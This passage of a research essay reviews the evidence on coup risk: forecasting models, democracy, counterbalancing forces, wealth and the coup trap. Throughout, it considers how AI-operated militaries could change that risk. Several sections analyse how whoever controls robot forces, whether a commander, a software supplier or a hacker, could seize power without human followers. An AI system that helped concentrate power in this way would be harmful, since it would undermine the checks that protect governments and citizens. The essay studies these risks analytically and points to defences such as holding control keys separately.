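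A much simpler rule, based only on whether a country has had a coup attempt in the previous 15 years, does nearly as well. Applied to Chin and Kirkpatrick's counts for 2020 to 2022, it has an AUC of about 0.82. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of coups differ slightly and the rule covers three years at once, but it suggests that the other predictors add only a modest amount. Cebotari and colleagues also say that their model is better at identifying which countries are vulnerable than when they are in danger. Sixteen of the 25 countries at the top of its list had no coup in the test period.

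A random forest can still reveal patterns that a straight-line regression misses. In this one, growth above about 5 or 6 percent a year does not reduce coup risk any further, and a bad economic year raises the risk more in a poor country than in a rich one. The second pattern may be another reason income failed the extreme bounds test, since Gassebner and colleagues did not test whether one predictor changes the effect of another.

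The forest's most important predictor was the share of elderly people in the population. Countries with few elderly people have more coups, but adding more would not in itself make a government safer. A young population goes along with poverty, weak institutions and many other conditions, and age structure may simply summarize them. Gassebner and colleagues had expected older populations to make coups easier, if anything. When they tested the closely related ratio of people over 64 to people of working age, it scored 0.71 with regional baselines and 0.52, almost a coin flip, with country baselines. Age structure helps distinguish high-risk countries such as Niger from low-risk ones such as Japan, but it changes too slowly to show when a particular country is in danger.

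More recent work has added little evidence about accuracy. Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2025), in *State Fragility*, repeat the result for 2020 to 2022 and withhold their forecasts for later years because they are politically sensitive, so outsiders can't check them against the coups that followed. Masunda (2025) proposes a random forest that would use live political, economic and security data to give early warning of coups in Africa.

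A proxy predicts coups only while it stays linked to whatever causes them. That link can shift even among human armies. In the 2024 forest model, weak economies and poor policies contributed most to coup risk from the 1970s to the 1990s, and political instability has mattered more since. Replacing soldiers with machines would be a much bigger change. If a rich country with an old population automated its army, its predicted risk would stay low, because the model's predictors cover demography, the economy, governance, unrest and policy, but not who can command the machines.

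## Do regime type and divided armed forces change the risk?

Democracy was not a robust predictor of coup attempts in the extreme bounds test, but a government's safety also depends on how often attempts succeed. Bell (2016), in *Coup d'État and Democracy*, used several datasets to compare democracies with civilian dictatorships. Both faced about the same number of attempts, but attempts against democracies were nearly twice as likely to succeed.

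Bell argues that democratic limits on a leader's power have two opposite effects, which leave the number of coup attempts about the same. Democracies are about half as likely as civilian dictatorships to use coup-related repression, so a general who falls out with the president has less reason to strike first. But a president who can't arrest a general on suspicion is also easier to overthrow.

Plotters in democracies may wait for better odds, which could explain their high success rate even if democratic governments are no easier to overthrow. In the formula from Gassebner and colleagues, a safe life under the present government raises S, the value of the status quo. If B is 10 and C is −10, increasing S from 0 to 4 raises the chance of success that plotters need from 50 to 70 percent.

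Researchers disagree about whether coup attempts are equally common in democracies and dictatorships. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, cites several studies for the view that democracies generally face fewer. Part of the disagreement may arise because Bell compares democracies only with civilian dictatorships. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral study, finds military regimes particularly vulnerable, so including them would make democracies look safer. Estimates from Baker and colleagues suggest a moderate difference. Moving from the bottom to the top of their 21-point democracy scale would lower an annual risk of 8 percent to about 5 percent.

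Many regimes are mixed, with parties and a legislature but no real chance of voting the ruler out. Kim and Sudduth studied whether such institutions protect dictators in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*. The Loop's summary, *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won't prevent your overthrow*, reports that they reduce leader reshuffling coups but not regime change coups. Insiders want to keep the benefits they get from these institutions, while outsiders get nothing and may resent the regime more. More than 62 percent of coups between 1946 and 2010 resulted in regime change, so the institutions do little to prevent the more common kind.

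Established routines may protect a government better than elections alone. *They Shoot Rulers* (Ieraci and Battera, 2023) links regular elections and turnover in government to fewer coups, or at least to coups that fail. Where these routines are weak and the president is strong, coups are more frequent and succeed more often. A young democracy may hold elections before the losers trust that they will get another chance to win. In November 2025, soldiers in Guinea-Bissau deposed the head of state shortly after an election they considered rigged, according to DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025).

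Bell's two effects would probably still apply to a general who commands robots, because the general still has a career to protect and the president still can't arrest people on suspicion. The effects are much less informative about a president whom the robots already obey.

### Legitimacy, age and civil society

A regime's type is only a rough guide to how firmly it is established. Belkin and Schofer (2003), in *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk*, attribute a country's vulnerability to lasting conditions, chiefly weak civil society, low legitimacy and a history of coups. They distinguish these from the short-term triggers of particular attempts, and Arbatli, in *Armies in Politics*, divides the research in the same way. Lasting conditions are not much use for ranking countries that share them. *Rethinking Coup Risk* criticizes structural explanations on this ground in sub-Saharan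 Africa, where many states have similar armies and weaknesses.

A government has legitimacy when people accept its right to rule, even if they dislike its policies. Soldiers who accept that right may refuse to join a coup, but this protection would disappear if machines replaced them. Legitimacy also makes civilians less willing to work for whoever overthrows the government, which would still matter if the coup-makers needed people to collect taxes, run ports or keep the power on.

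Older regimes also face less risk. Baker and colleagues' estimates imply that if a new regime had a risk of 8 percent a year, an otherwise identical regime fifty years older would have a risk of a little over 4 percent. This may be partly because people get used to obeying a regime, but average risk would fall with age even if no regime became safer, because the fragile ones collapse early. Suppose 50 regimes have a 20 percent chance of falling each year and another 50 have a 2 percent chance. The average risk starts at 11 percent. After ten years, about 5 of the fragile regimes and 41 of the sturdy ones remain, and the average risk is about 4 percent.

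Neither explanation should much reassure an old regime that automates its army. The machines would not have grown up obeying it, and its survival through decades of human plots doesn't show that it could withstand someone who can seize power without followers.

Civil society consists of the organizations that people run outside the state, such as unions, churches and professional associations. They can organize strikes and protests against a coup. When Burkina Faso's presidential guard seized power in September 2015, protests broke out. Böhmelt, Pilster and Tago report in *Naval Forces and Civil-Military Relations* that four days after the seizure, leaders of the regular army announced that their troops were marching on the capital to restore President Michel Kafando. The protests showed that the guard didn't control most of the country, but the threat of force came from the army.

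Naunihal Singh, whose account of coup broadcasts Davidson drew on, thinks that coups depend on coordination within the military and that public support affects neither the number of attempts nor their success. Böhmelt and colleagues think this goes too far. They quote Golbery do Couto e Silva, a Brazilian general involved in several coup attempts in the 1960s, who said that plotters are always a minority and need public opinion to help convince the other officers. But even on Golbery's account, civilians stop coups largely by influencing soldiers. If robots replaced those soldiers, a crowd could influence only the people who control the robots.

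Public pressure can also lead to a coup, as in October 2025, when Madagascar's military deposed the president after weeks of protests. Böhmelt and colleagues use data on all states from 1970 to 2007 and find that coup attempts are more common where the navy is large relative to the army. They argue that navies have closer ties to the urban middle class, through recruitment and the location of their bases, and so take up its political demands. Robots have no such ties, so public anger would be less likely to spread to an AI-operated force.

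### How governments divide their forces

Counterbalancing means setting up rival armed bodies that can block one another. *Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did it. Their rulers relied on people with special loyalties to them, built a parallel military, and created several internal security agencies. They also encouraged professional skill in the regular army and funded the parallel forces and security agencies well.

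A parallel military needs ground troops close enough to stop other troops from reaching the centers of government, but it doesn't need to be able to win a war against the army. It also needs its own line of command. In Hamilton College's *How to Prevent Coups D'Etat*, an interview about a book of the same name, the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that a rival force might report to an interior ministry or directly to the ruler, but not through the military chain of command.

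Few governments achieve this degree of separation. Jin (2024), in an article also called *Coup-proofing*, estimated how thoroughly 76 countries, excluding long-standing democracies, protected themselves against coups between 1965 and 2005. Jin inferred the extent of coup-proofing from 16 yes-or-no items, such as whether a country had a secret police or a civilian defense minister. Even countries with little coup-proofing often had a militarized police force. Units with an independent line of command, and units within 60 miles of the capital that were outside the regular chain of command, tended to appear only where coup-proofing was very extensive.

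A simple count of armed organizations would treat a palace guard of 500 as equal to an army of 100,000. Researchers therefore often use the effective number of forces, where s is each force's share of the total strength:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Two equal forces give an N of 2. If one force has 90 percent of the strength and the other has 10 percent, N is about 1.2.

### Fewer successes, but not fewer attempts

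Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, find that coup attempts become less likely as a country moves from one dominant force toward two of equal strength, then more likely as it divides its forces further. One possible reason is that two equal forces can block each other, while each of many small forces may leave it to the others to resist a coup. Studies that measure counterbalancing in other ways, including Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) and De Bruin's book, get different results.

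| Study and measure | Period | Coup attempts | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell (2012), effective number of ground forces | 1961–2000 | No clear relationship | No clear relationship |
| Powell (2012), presence of paramilitary forces | 1961–2000 | Fewer | Lower |
| Böhmelt and Pilster, balance between rival forces | 1975–1999 | Fewest with about two equal forces | No clear relationship |
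| De Bruin, forces outside military command | 1960–2010 | No fewer, and more in the year after a new force appears | Lower |

De Bruin's measure fits the theory best because it includes only forces that could plausibly stop a coup. De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and other sources to establish where each force in 110 countries was based and who supervised, staffed and equipped it (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). Gutmann, who co-wrote the extreme bounds study in which the number of military organizations had no robust effect, would like to see the old and new measures compared directly.

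In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), De Bruin also used sixteen case studies to examine why counterbalancing makes coups fail. The cases suggest that members of rival forces resist a coup because new rulers might demote or disband them. They gave less support to another explanation, that rival forces make a plot harder to organize because their commanders seldom have an innocent reason to meet. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's book, twelve of the sixteen attempts failed.

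Setting up a rival force can provoke the army. De Bruin finds that a coup attempt becomes more likely in the following year, and suggests resentment among existing soldiers as the cause. But De Bruin can't rule out the reverse, that leaders create new forces because they already expect a coup. The type of force also seems to matter. New popular militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. In the case studies, Sierra Leone and Cuba successfully introduced paramilitary police, but the leaders who created Mali's militia and Ghana's presidential guard were overthrown anyway.

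These results help show whether making coups easier leads to more of them, which Baker and colleagues could not determine from their model. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that a higher expected chance of success leads to more attempts. Yet democracy seems to raise the chance of success, and counterbalancing to lower it, without much change in the number of attempts. These findings are compatible if democracy also weakens the motive for a coup, by giving rivals less to fear, and counterbalancing strengthens it, by giving the army a new guard to resent. If AI-operated forces made coups easier without also weakening the motive for them, attempts would probably become more common.

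Even when counterbalancing works, an armed rival force makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. De Bruin contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with the 1965 attempt, which led to civil war. Powell's 2017 study of dictatorships from 1971 to 2011 finds that heavy coup-proofing is associated with more civil wars, but only when coup risk is high. Leaders who fear a coup hesitate to send their best units away from the capital. In 2014, Iraq's prime minister, Nuri al-Maliki, deployed elite forces around Baghdad amid rumors of a coup, while as many as 30,000 regular soldiers reportedly fled from about 800 Islamic State fighters in the north.

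Rulers who survive one or more coups remain at risk. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing gives rulers more time but leaves the underlying risk high.

### Benin and Niger

In early December 2025, soldiers calling themselves the Military Committee for Renewal announced that they had taken power in Benin. President Patrice Talon's government largely regained control within hours. The presidential guard intervened, and Nigeria, France and a task force from ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, helped with intelligence and logistics. The announcement apparently failed to convince enough other soldiers that the coup had already succeeded.

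The mutiny in Niger lasted longer, with fighting from around midnight on August 28 until late the next day, according to ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026). Young soldiers took comrades hostage at an air base at the capital's airport, and others clashed with loyalists near the presidential palace. The mutineers, many of whom had been fighting jihadists, apparently acted out of anger at worsening security and the mass killing of soldiers. The authorities displayed dozens of arrested or dead mutineers on state television.

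The mutineers in Niger outnumbered the presidential guard that confronted them, and they held out at the base for several hours. Then Russia's Africa Corps, which has only about 200 to 300 personnel in the country, intervened on the ground and from the air. Russia's ambassador said this intervention was particularly important in defeating the mutiny. The Russians didn't share the mutineers' grievances, which makes foreign guards a rough stand-in for AI forces.

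Both cases fit De Bruin's finding that rival forces help defeat coups but don't deter them. Neither case shows how much the guards achieved alone, because both governments had foreign help. Presidential guards can also stage coups themselves, as in Burkina Faso in 2015. In Niger in 2023, the presidential guard overthrew the elected president, and its commander, Abdourahamane Tchiani, became the junta's leader.

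### Rival machines with the same controller

Human rival forces resist coups partly because their members fear for their jobs. Robots have no such fear, but their commanders might, and designers could program the robots to defend the government against any attack. This might work better than human guards, who can hesitate or change sides. It might also make escalation more likely, because soldiers' reluctance to kill comrades would not restrain either side.

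All of this requires the forces to have different controllers. Suppose a government has five robot forces of equal strength under five ministries. The effective number of forces, N, is 5. If three of them install software updates from the same supplier, someone who corrupts those updates controls 60 percent of the total strength. For that person, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and N falls to about 2.3. If a single command account can override all five forces, N is 1 for whoever holds the account. The organization chart would look the same in all three situations. The useful number for AI-operated forces is therefore the number of independent controllers, which has to be worked out separately for generals, suppliers and hackers.

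Counterbalancing also does little to stop a self-coup, in which a leader already in office illegally seizes more power. De Bruin's book covers only coups against leaders. Presidential guards are independent of the army, but they usually answer to the president. A government that divided its robot forces in the same way could be well protected against its generals but have no protection against its own president. Preventing a self-coup would require putting some of the robots under an authority that the president can't dismiss or override.

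The rise in risk after a government creates a new force could matter most while automation is still under way, because a robot guard set up beside a human army is a rival to soldiers who are still there and might resent it. Governments may be able to choose a safer moment to introduce such a guard. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research suggesting that the success of coup-proofing depends on its timing. But soldiers who expect robots to replace them have a reason to act early, before there are enough machines to stop them.

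## Why do rich countries have so few coups?

Coups mostly happen in poor countries. In the data Baker and colleagues used, income per head was typically about $3,100 in a year with a coup and about $5,400 in a year without one. Rich countries can also best afford to automate their armies, so it matters how wealth protects a government and whether that protection would last if machines replaced soldiers.

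### Separating cause from effect

Poverty may cause coups, but coups may also cause poverty, for example by scaring off investors. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, tried to separate the two using data on 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They estimated two equations together, which in simplified form are:

coup risk = a × income + b × growth + other causes of coups

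growth = c × coup risk + other causes of growth

Telling b from c requires at least one variable that directly affects only growth and another that directly affects only coups. *Political Instability and Economic Growth* (Alesina, Ozler and colleagues, 1992) used the same method to study changes of government. It used primary school enrollment as the variable for growth, and recent cabinet reshuffles as one of the variables for changes of government.

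The estimation has two stages. The first predicts growth from all the outside variables, then adds the unexplained part of growth to the equation for coups. This accounts for shocks, such as a war, that affect both growth and coups. The second stage derives the coefficients from these results.

Londregan and Poole found that poverty made coups much more likely, while coups did little to slow growth. They also found that one coup made another more likely. *Thailand, Ghana and the Military "Coup Trap"* (2005), an extract in The Globalist from a book by the economist Benjamin Friedman, reports that each doubling of income per head cut the chance of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. It attributes this figure to a "classic study" by the researchers who suggested the idea of a coup trap, almost certainly Londregan and Poole.

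Later estimates are smaller. *Grand Extortion* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2006) used worldwide data on successful coups up to 2003 and estimated the risk for an average country at 1.57 percent a year.

| Estimate | Coups counted | Change in yearly risk when income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Londregan and Poole | Successful, 1950–1982 | −40% to −70%, by region |
| Collier and Hoeffler | Successful, up to 2003 | −26% |
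| Baker and colleagues | Attempts and plots, 1950–2021 | −21% |

The definitions, periods and controls differ. Collier and Hoeffler control for regime type and the time since the last coup. If poverty causes coups partly through unstable regimes or earlier coups, their estimate leaves out that part of poverty's effect.

### From a coefficient to a risk

The last figure in the table comes from a probit coefficient of −0.179 on the natural logarithm of income. The conversion starts from the base rate of 8 percent a year in those data:

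1. Find the point on the standard normal curve with 8 percent of the area below it, which is −1.405.
2. Doubling income adds 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, to the logarithm of income. Multiplying 0.693 by −0.179 gives −0.124.
3. Add this to the starting point, which gives −1.529.
4. Find the area below the new point, which is 6.3 percent.

Doubling a country's income lowers its yearly coup risk from 8 to about 6.3 percent. The coefficient has a standard error of 0.025, so the range within the margin of error is about 5.9 to 6.7 percent.

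The proportional drop depends on the starting risk. Doubling income would lower a 4 percent risk to about 3 percent, a drop of 24 percent instead of 21. Five doublings of income, from $2,000 to $64,000 per head, would lower an 8 percent risk to about 2 percent. Collier and Hoeffler similarly note that the modest effect they estimate produces large differences in risk because incomes differ so much between countries.

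### Being rich and getting richer

These estimates come largely from comparing rich countries with poor ones. In a regression covering seven five-year periods, richer countries had fewer coups, but with a separate baseline for each country, the risk did not detectably fall as a country's income rose. Income also failed the extreme bounds test with either country or regional baselines.

One possible reason is that income changes too slowly within each country for seven periods to reveal a real effect. The other is that income never mattered much, and some lasting feature of rich countries, such as strong courts, made them both rich and safe from coups. A regression with country baselines can't distinguish between these explanations.

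Regional averages suggest that coup rates depend on more than income. Alesina and colleagues report that from 1960 to 1982, average income was about $3,000 per head in Latin America and $1,150 in Africa. Yet Latin American countries had a successful coup in 7.8 percent of country-years, compared with 5.7 percent for African countries. Alesina and colleagues suspect that the records omit some political unrest in Africa, which may explain part of the gap. But a great many coups would have to be missing for Africa's true rate to exceed Latin America's by as much as income alone would predict.

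Thailand and Ghana are another pair that doesn't fit the link between higher income and fewer coups. Friedman's extract contrasts them because they had almost the same income per head around 1980, but by 2005 Thailand had reached $7,500 and Ghana only $2,200. Ghana's first coup, in 1966, began a series that produced five military governments in 15 years. But Ghana has had no successful coup since 1981, while Thailand's army seized power in 1991, 2006 and 2014.

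### Rich countries that had coups anyway

Some of the richest countries to have had coups got their money from oil and gas. In Qatar, the crown prince deposed his father, the emir, in 1995. In Gabon, where oil has raised incomes well above the African average, the commander of the presidential guard overthrew the president in 2023. Insiders replaced the leader in both cases, which fits Chin, Carter and Wright's finding that poverty predicts coups against a whole regime but not coups that only change its leaders.

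Other exceptions were countries whose armies had a long record of running politics. In Spain, a lieutenant colonel and 200 members of the Civil Guard tried to overthrow the young democracy in February 1981, a little over five years after the dictator Francisco Franco died. Turkey's generals took power in 1980 and imposed a new constitution in 1982. According to *Political Man on Horseback* (Meyersson, 2016), the country's generals typically claimed the right to have their preferred candidate elected president. Turkey was much richer by 2016, when part of the army attempted another coup and failed.

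The students' study published by LSE supports this pattern. Its strongest predictor of coups was military influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable. This measure partly overlaps with coups themselves, since an army that has already staged one usually has influence. Even so, the result suggests that a rich country isn't safe from coups if its army already takes part in government.

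The Cline Center's count adds the United States in 2021, although that attack did not come from the army.

### Slumps

A country's income level changes slowly, but its growth rate can collapse within a year. Friedman's extract compares growth in income per head from the 1960s to the early 1980s, a period with 121 coups and similar irregular changes of government:

| | Year of a coup | Year of a major but lawful change of government | Year with no major change |
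|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | −1.4% | +1.4% | +2.7% |
| Africa | −2.6% | −0.8% | +1.9% |
| Asia | +1.0% | +1.4% | +3.5% |

Income was still rising in Asia's coup years, but more slowly than usual. Worldwide, growth was 4.1 percentage points lower in coup years than in years without coups. The coups themselves probably caused part of that gap, since Aya and Tucker estimate that a coup lowers growth by about 2.3 points in the same year.

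Studies that measure growth before the coup still find an effect. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* finds that in autocracies, a recession in the previous year is linked to a 47 percent higher chance of a coup attempt, while income level has only a weak effect. Collier and Hoeffler estimate that each extra percentage point of growth cuts the risk by 3.9 percent. Alesina and colleagues' joint model also links slow growth to coups in the same year, but not to ordinary changes of government.

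Drought and heat provide a better test, because they slow growth in many countries and coup plotters can't cause them. *Revisiting Economic Shocks and Coups* (Kim 2016) used rainfall and temperature to isolate the effect of weather on growth. A drop of 6 to 8 points in weather-driven growth raised the chance of a coup attempt by 9 to 11 percentage points. In an ordinary regression, the same drop in growth raised it by at most 0.6 points.

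Kim attributes some of this difference to bad data. Growth figures from four standard sources have correlations of only 0.49 to 0.78 with each other. If the errors in each source are independent, errors of that size would typically make an ordinary regression understate the effect by about half. That is too little to explain the whole gap between Kim's two estimates, which differ by a factor of at least 15. Bad weather may also provoke coups in ways other than slowing growth, such as by raising food prices. The weather results are good evidence that slumps cause coups, but they probably overstate the effect.

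Kim also found that changes in income caused by oil prices, which tend to last much longer, had little effect on coups. Kim argues that a lasting slump makes a coup easier but also leaves less to win. The formula from Gassebner and colleagues shows how this could work. With S at 0, B at 10 and C at −30, plotters need a 75 percent chance of success. Suppose a slump raises their chance from 70 to 80 percent. If the slump is temporary and B stays at 10, a coup becomes worthwhile. If it is permanent and halves B to 5, plotters need an 86 percent chance, so a coup is still not worthwhile.

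Economic slumps would probably matter less with AI-operated forces. Kim finds that slumps raise the risk of a coup partly by causing protests, which may help potential plotters coordinate. A controller who needs no partners could ignore the protests, although one who expects civilians to resist might still wait until the government is unpopular.

Automation could also make a country permanently much richer. By Kim's reasoning, this wealth would make the government harder to overthrow but also more valuable to capture, so it might not reduce the risk of a coup at all.

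### Stable countries growing rich

The simplest explanation for why rich countries have few coups is that countries without coups have time to grow rich, while coups keep other countries poor. Londregan and Poole found little sign of this, but most later work disagrees with them. Alesina and colleagues, who had access to Londregan's data, found that a high risk of coups does slow growth. They attribute the difference from Londregan and Poole's result mainly to their choice of variables.

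More recent estimates also find substantial damage:

- *Political Stability and Economic Prosperity* (2020) uses coups in a sample of 180 countries to study instability, and finds that it lowers growth by 2 to 3 percentage points.
- Grier, Grier and Moncrieff (2025), in *Uncertain Times*, find that coups reduce income per head by 10 to 12 percent within five years.
- Meyersson compares successful coups with failed ones. In more democratic countries, success lowered growth by 1 to 1.3 points a year for a decade. In autocracies, the estimated effect was small, imprecise and sometimes positive.

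This damage is too small to explain the whole pattern. If each coup permanently cut a country's income by 11 percent, six coups would halve it. In the worked example, an 11 percent loss of income would raise the yearly risk of a coup from 8 percent to only about 8.3 percent. But coups are only the most visible part of political instability, and a country where investors constantly fear a coup may stay poor even in years without one.

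To the extent that this explanation is right, wealth is a sign of past stability and does not itself prevent coups. A country's wealth would show only that it had avoided coups by human soldiers, which is weak evidence about whether it would be safe with AI-operated forces.

### Officers' careers and the size of the prize

Officers in rich countries usually have decent pay, reliable pensions and the option of a civilian career, so they have more to lose from a failed coup. Ambitious people there can also get rich in business, which makes seizing the state less attractive than it is in poor countries, where government may be the only route to wealth.

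In both arguments, wealth makes plotters more cautious only if what they would give up or suffer grows faster than what they could win. Suppose the status quo (S) is worth 4 to plotters, a successful coup (B) is worth 10 and a failed one (C) is worth −10, so that they need a 70 percent chance of success. If doubling income doubles all three values, the threshold is still 70 percent. But if S rises to 8 and C falls to −20 while B rises only to 14, the threshold becomes 82 percent.

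There is some evidence that coups are more likely when holding power is more lucrative. Kim's oil results point that way, as does Collier and Hoeffler's finding on foreign aid, much of which passes through the government. Raising aid from the average of 5.4 percent of national income to the African level of 9.9 percent increases the risk of a coup by 37 percent.

The evidence on careers is weaker. Neither Collier and Hoeffler nor Baker and colleagues measure what officers could earn elsewhere. Poverty also doesn't predict leader reshuffling coups, which good careers should discourage if they keep officers loyal. This may be because the insiders who carry out those coups are well paid even in poor countries.

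In Baker and colleagues' data, average income was almost identical in the years of failed and successful coups, and in their model it has no detectable effect on whether an attempt succeeds. Wealth therefore seems to prevent coup attempts rather than make them fail. This is indirect evidence for explanations based on motives, unless plotters in rich countries are waiting for better odds, as those in democracies may do.

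Machines have no careers or pensions to lose, so career motives would apply only to the generals, technicians and executives who remain. Most of them would be well paid, which might keep them loyal if they mainly want a comfortable life. But for someone who wants power, a rich country is a bigger prize than a poor one because its government controls far more money and weapons. Rich countries may have been protected until now because anyone with such ambitions needed help from many people who preferred a quiet career.

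### Economies that force cannot run

Another possible reason is that soldiers can seize a rich country but can't run its economy. They can occupy a mine or a port and collect the revenue, but it is much harder to force engineers to design good products or investors to keep their money in the country. Coup plotters who expect the economy to collapse may decide that the country isn't worth taking.

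The economic damage from coups fits this account. Grier and colleagues trace the loss of income largely to lower investment, a weaker rule of law and more repression. Meyersson finds that coups against democracies lead to more debt and more frequent severe economic crises. He also finds that they tend to reverse economic reforms, contrary to the common hope that soldiers will push through unpopular but necessary ones. These findings don't show that plotters expect the damage or care about it.

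Workers can also put pressure on coup leaders sooner. In Bolivia in November 1979, Colonel Alberto Natusch seized power, met unexpected resistance, especially from labor unions, and resigned after about two weeks. He held power long enough for the coup to count as a success under Powell and Thyne's seven-day rule, although Meyersson describes it as a failure. Bolivia was one of the poorer countries in Latin America, so workers can have this kind of leverage even in a poor economy if it can't run without them.

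This protection would remain after the army was automated as long as the economy still depended on people, because robots that can guard a palace can't necessarily run a hospital or a power station.

If AI systems also did most of the economy's work, a rich country would start to resemble an oil state, where few people are needed to produce a large income. Whoever controlled the machines could keep most of the output without winning anyone's cooperation. Qatar and Gabon are only two cases, but they show that such wealth doesn't rule out a coup. Foreign suppliers might have more leverage than domestic workers in an automated economy, because it would still need chips and spare parts.

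### Institutions and publics

Rich countries also tend to have independent courts, established parties and a public that expects to choose its government. These change slowly, which could explain why the income effect disappears when a model gives each country its own baseline. Their weakness could also explain why Latin America had more coups than its income would predict. *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap* uses data on 18 Latin American countries across the twentieth century and finds that open political competition ended their cycles of instability.

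Collier and Hoeffler's results give this explanation less support. They tested political checks and balances and press freedom, and neither had a significant effect on coup risk. Partly democratic regimes faced about twice the risk of full democracies or full autocracies, so better institutions don't consistently mean fewer coups. But scores for institutions are crude and don't measure whether the army accepts the rules. If that is what matters, both studies may be right.

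The attempt in Spain shows how an institution can stop a coup. The plotters may have believed that King Juan Carlos would support them, and they gave up shortly after he publicly denounced them. Meyersson quotes a remark attributed to one of the conspirators: "The next time, cut the King's phone line!" The king had no troops of his own at hand, so his authority depended on officers willing to obey him.

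Whether this protection would persist with AI-operated forces depends on how governments build them. A king's broadcast would have no effect on machines that follow only their controller's commands. It could work if the machines had to check who the lawful authority was, or if a court or legislature held a separate key that could shut them down.

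## Why does one coup make another likelier?

Coups keep happening in the same countries. Cebotari and colleagues report 23 attempts in Bolivia, 20 in Argentina and 17 in Sudan between 1950 and September 2023. Of the countries that had any attempts, about 80 percent had more than one. About half of the 192 countries had none, whereas only about 15 would have had none if all 491 attempts had fallen at random.

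Researchers call this pattern the coup trap. Each coup may help cause the next, as the name implies, or some countries may have a higher underlying risk, in which case a coup is a sign of that risk but doesn't add to it. The difference matters for AI-operated forces because, if a coup makes another likelier through its effects on officers, replacing them with machines might end that effect, but it wouldn't remove a lasting weakness in the state.

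### A trap with no after-effect

Suppose half of all countries have a 20 percent risk of a coup every year, the other half have a 1 percent risk, and a coup changes nothing. Out of every 21 coups, 20 happen in the risky half. The risk in the year after a coup is therefore

(20/21 × 20%) + (1/21 × 1%) ≈ 19%

Countries that have just had a year without a coup are a more even mix, with 80 risky ones for every 99 safe ones. Their risk is

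(80/179 × 20%) + (99/179 × 1%) ≈ 9.5%

A recent coup seems to double the risk, although by assumption it has no effect at all.

The extra risk even fades with time, because each quiet year makes it more likely that a country belongs to the safe half. This makes studies of fading hard to interpret. Collier and Hoeffler (2005), in *Coup Traps*, a preliminary draft, used reports of 145 plots, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups in Africa. They split each year into five periods of 73 days, because some countries had several events in one year. (Togo had five attempts in 1991.) The average country had a 10.4 percent chance of a new plot each year, and doubling the time since the last plot cut the risk by 62.7 percent. The average time was just under nine years, so it is possible to work out roughly what their model implies for other intervals:

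| Years since the last event | Yearly risk of a plot, implied by Collier and Hoeffler | Yearly risk of a coup in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 19% |
| 9 | 10% | 15% |
| 17 | 4% | 8% |

The African risk falls faster, but a different mix of risky and safe countries would bring the two columns closer. Collier and Hoeffler write that some countries are coup-prone "not because of a fixed effect" but because they never get out of the dangerous period after a plot. But their regressions don't give each country its own baseline, so they can't rule out fixed differences between countries.

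Two later estimates have the same problem. In Cebotari and colleagues' model, the risk is higher after three or more coups and drops clearly only after about 23 years without one. In the students' study published by LSE, a coup in the past five years is associated with about 10 percentage points of extra risk. The same comparison in the invented example gives a gap of about 13 points.

### Evidence for a real after-effect

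Londregan and Poole modeled income and coups together and still found that a coup raised the chance of more. Poverty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but other lasting differences between countries might, such as their courts, their ethnic politics and the traditions of their armies.

Country baselines remove all such constant differences, and the time since the last coup still mattered when Gassebner and colleagues used them. A real after-effect has to be strong to show up in this test, because comparing years within a country makes a coup look as if it prevents the next one, especially in countries that have had only a few. For example, a country might have exactly two coups in ten years, at random. If one of them happened this year, the other is equally likely to fall in any of the other nine years, so the chance of a coup next year is one in nine. If there was no coup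 this year, the chance is two in nine.

But country baselines can't account for dangers that last several years and then end. A long insurgency, for example, could provoke three coups in a row without any of them causing the next.

The histories of individual countries are also evidence that differences in coup risk between countries are not purely fixed. In African data up to 2001 described by The Wilson Quarterly, Benin had six coups, as many as Nigeria and Burkina Faso. All six came between 1963 and 1972, and nobody overthrew the government in the next half century, which would be almost impossible if the risk had stayed at its early level. But Botswana, Cape Verde and Mauritius did not have even a reported plot in the same data, as one would expect if some countries were always safer.

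*The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Lehoucq, 2026) takes a position between the two, based on more than 320 coups and coup attempts in 18 countries from 1900 to 2014. It argues that the formal and informal rules of political competition determine which countries fall into the trap, and that people can change those rules. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian coalitions survived attacks on their authority and negotiated a way out through elections. Rulers in Mexico and Nicaragua instead purged rivals from the security forces, bought off or exiled civilian opponents, and built long-lasting dictatorships.

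A coup probably does raise later risk, then, but by much less than the raw gap between countries with and without a recent coup.

### How a coup could lead to another

A successful coup shows later plotters that it can be done. On October 14, 2025, an elite Malagasy army unit called CAPSAT forced out President Andry Rajoelina. Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*, written by the leader of the team behind the Colpus dataset, points out that the same unit had helped bring him to power in March 2009. CAPSAT's soldiers had good reason to expect the rest of the army to accept the 2025 coup, since it had accepted the earlier one. But large protests came before both coups, and the country was very poor throughout, so the 2025 coup might have happened even without the one in 2009.

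Plotters who win also go unpunished, which makes another attempt seem less risky. Colonel Assimi Goïta led Mali's coup of August 2020, became vice-president of the transitional government, and deposed its leaders in May 2021.

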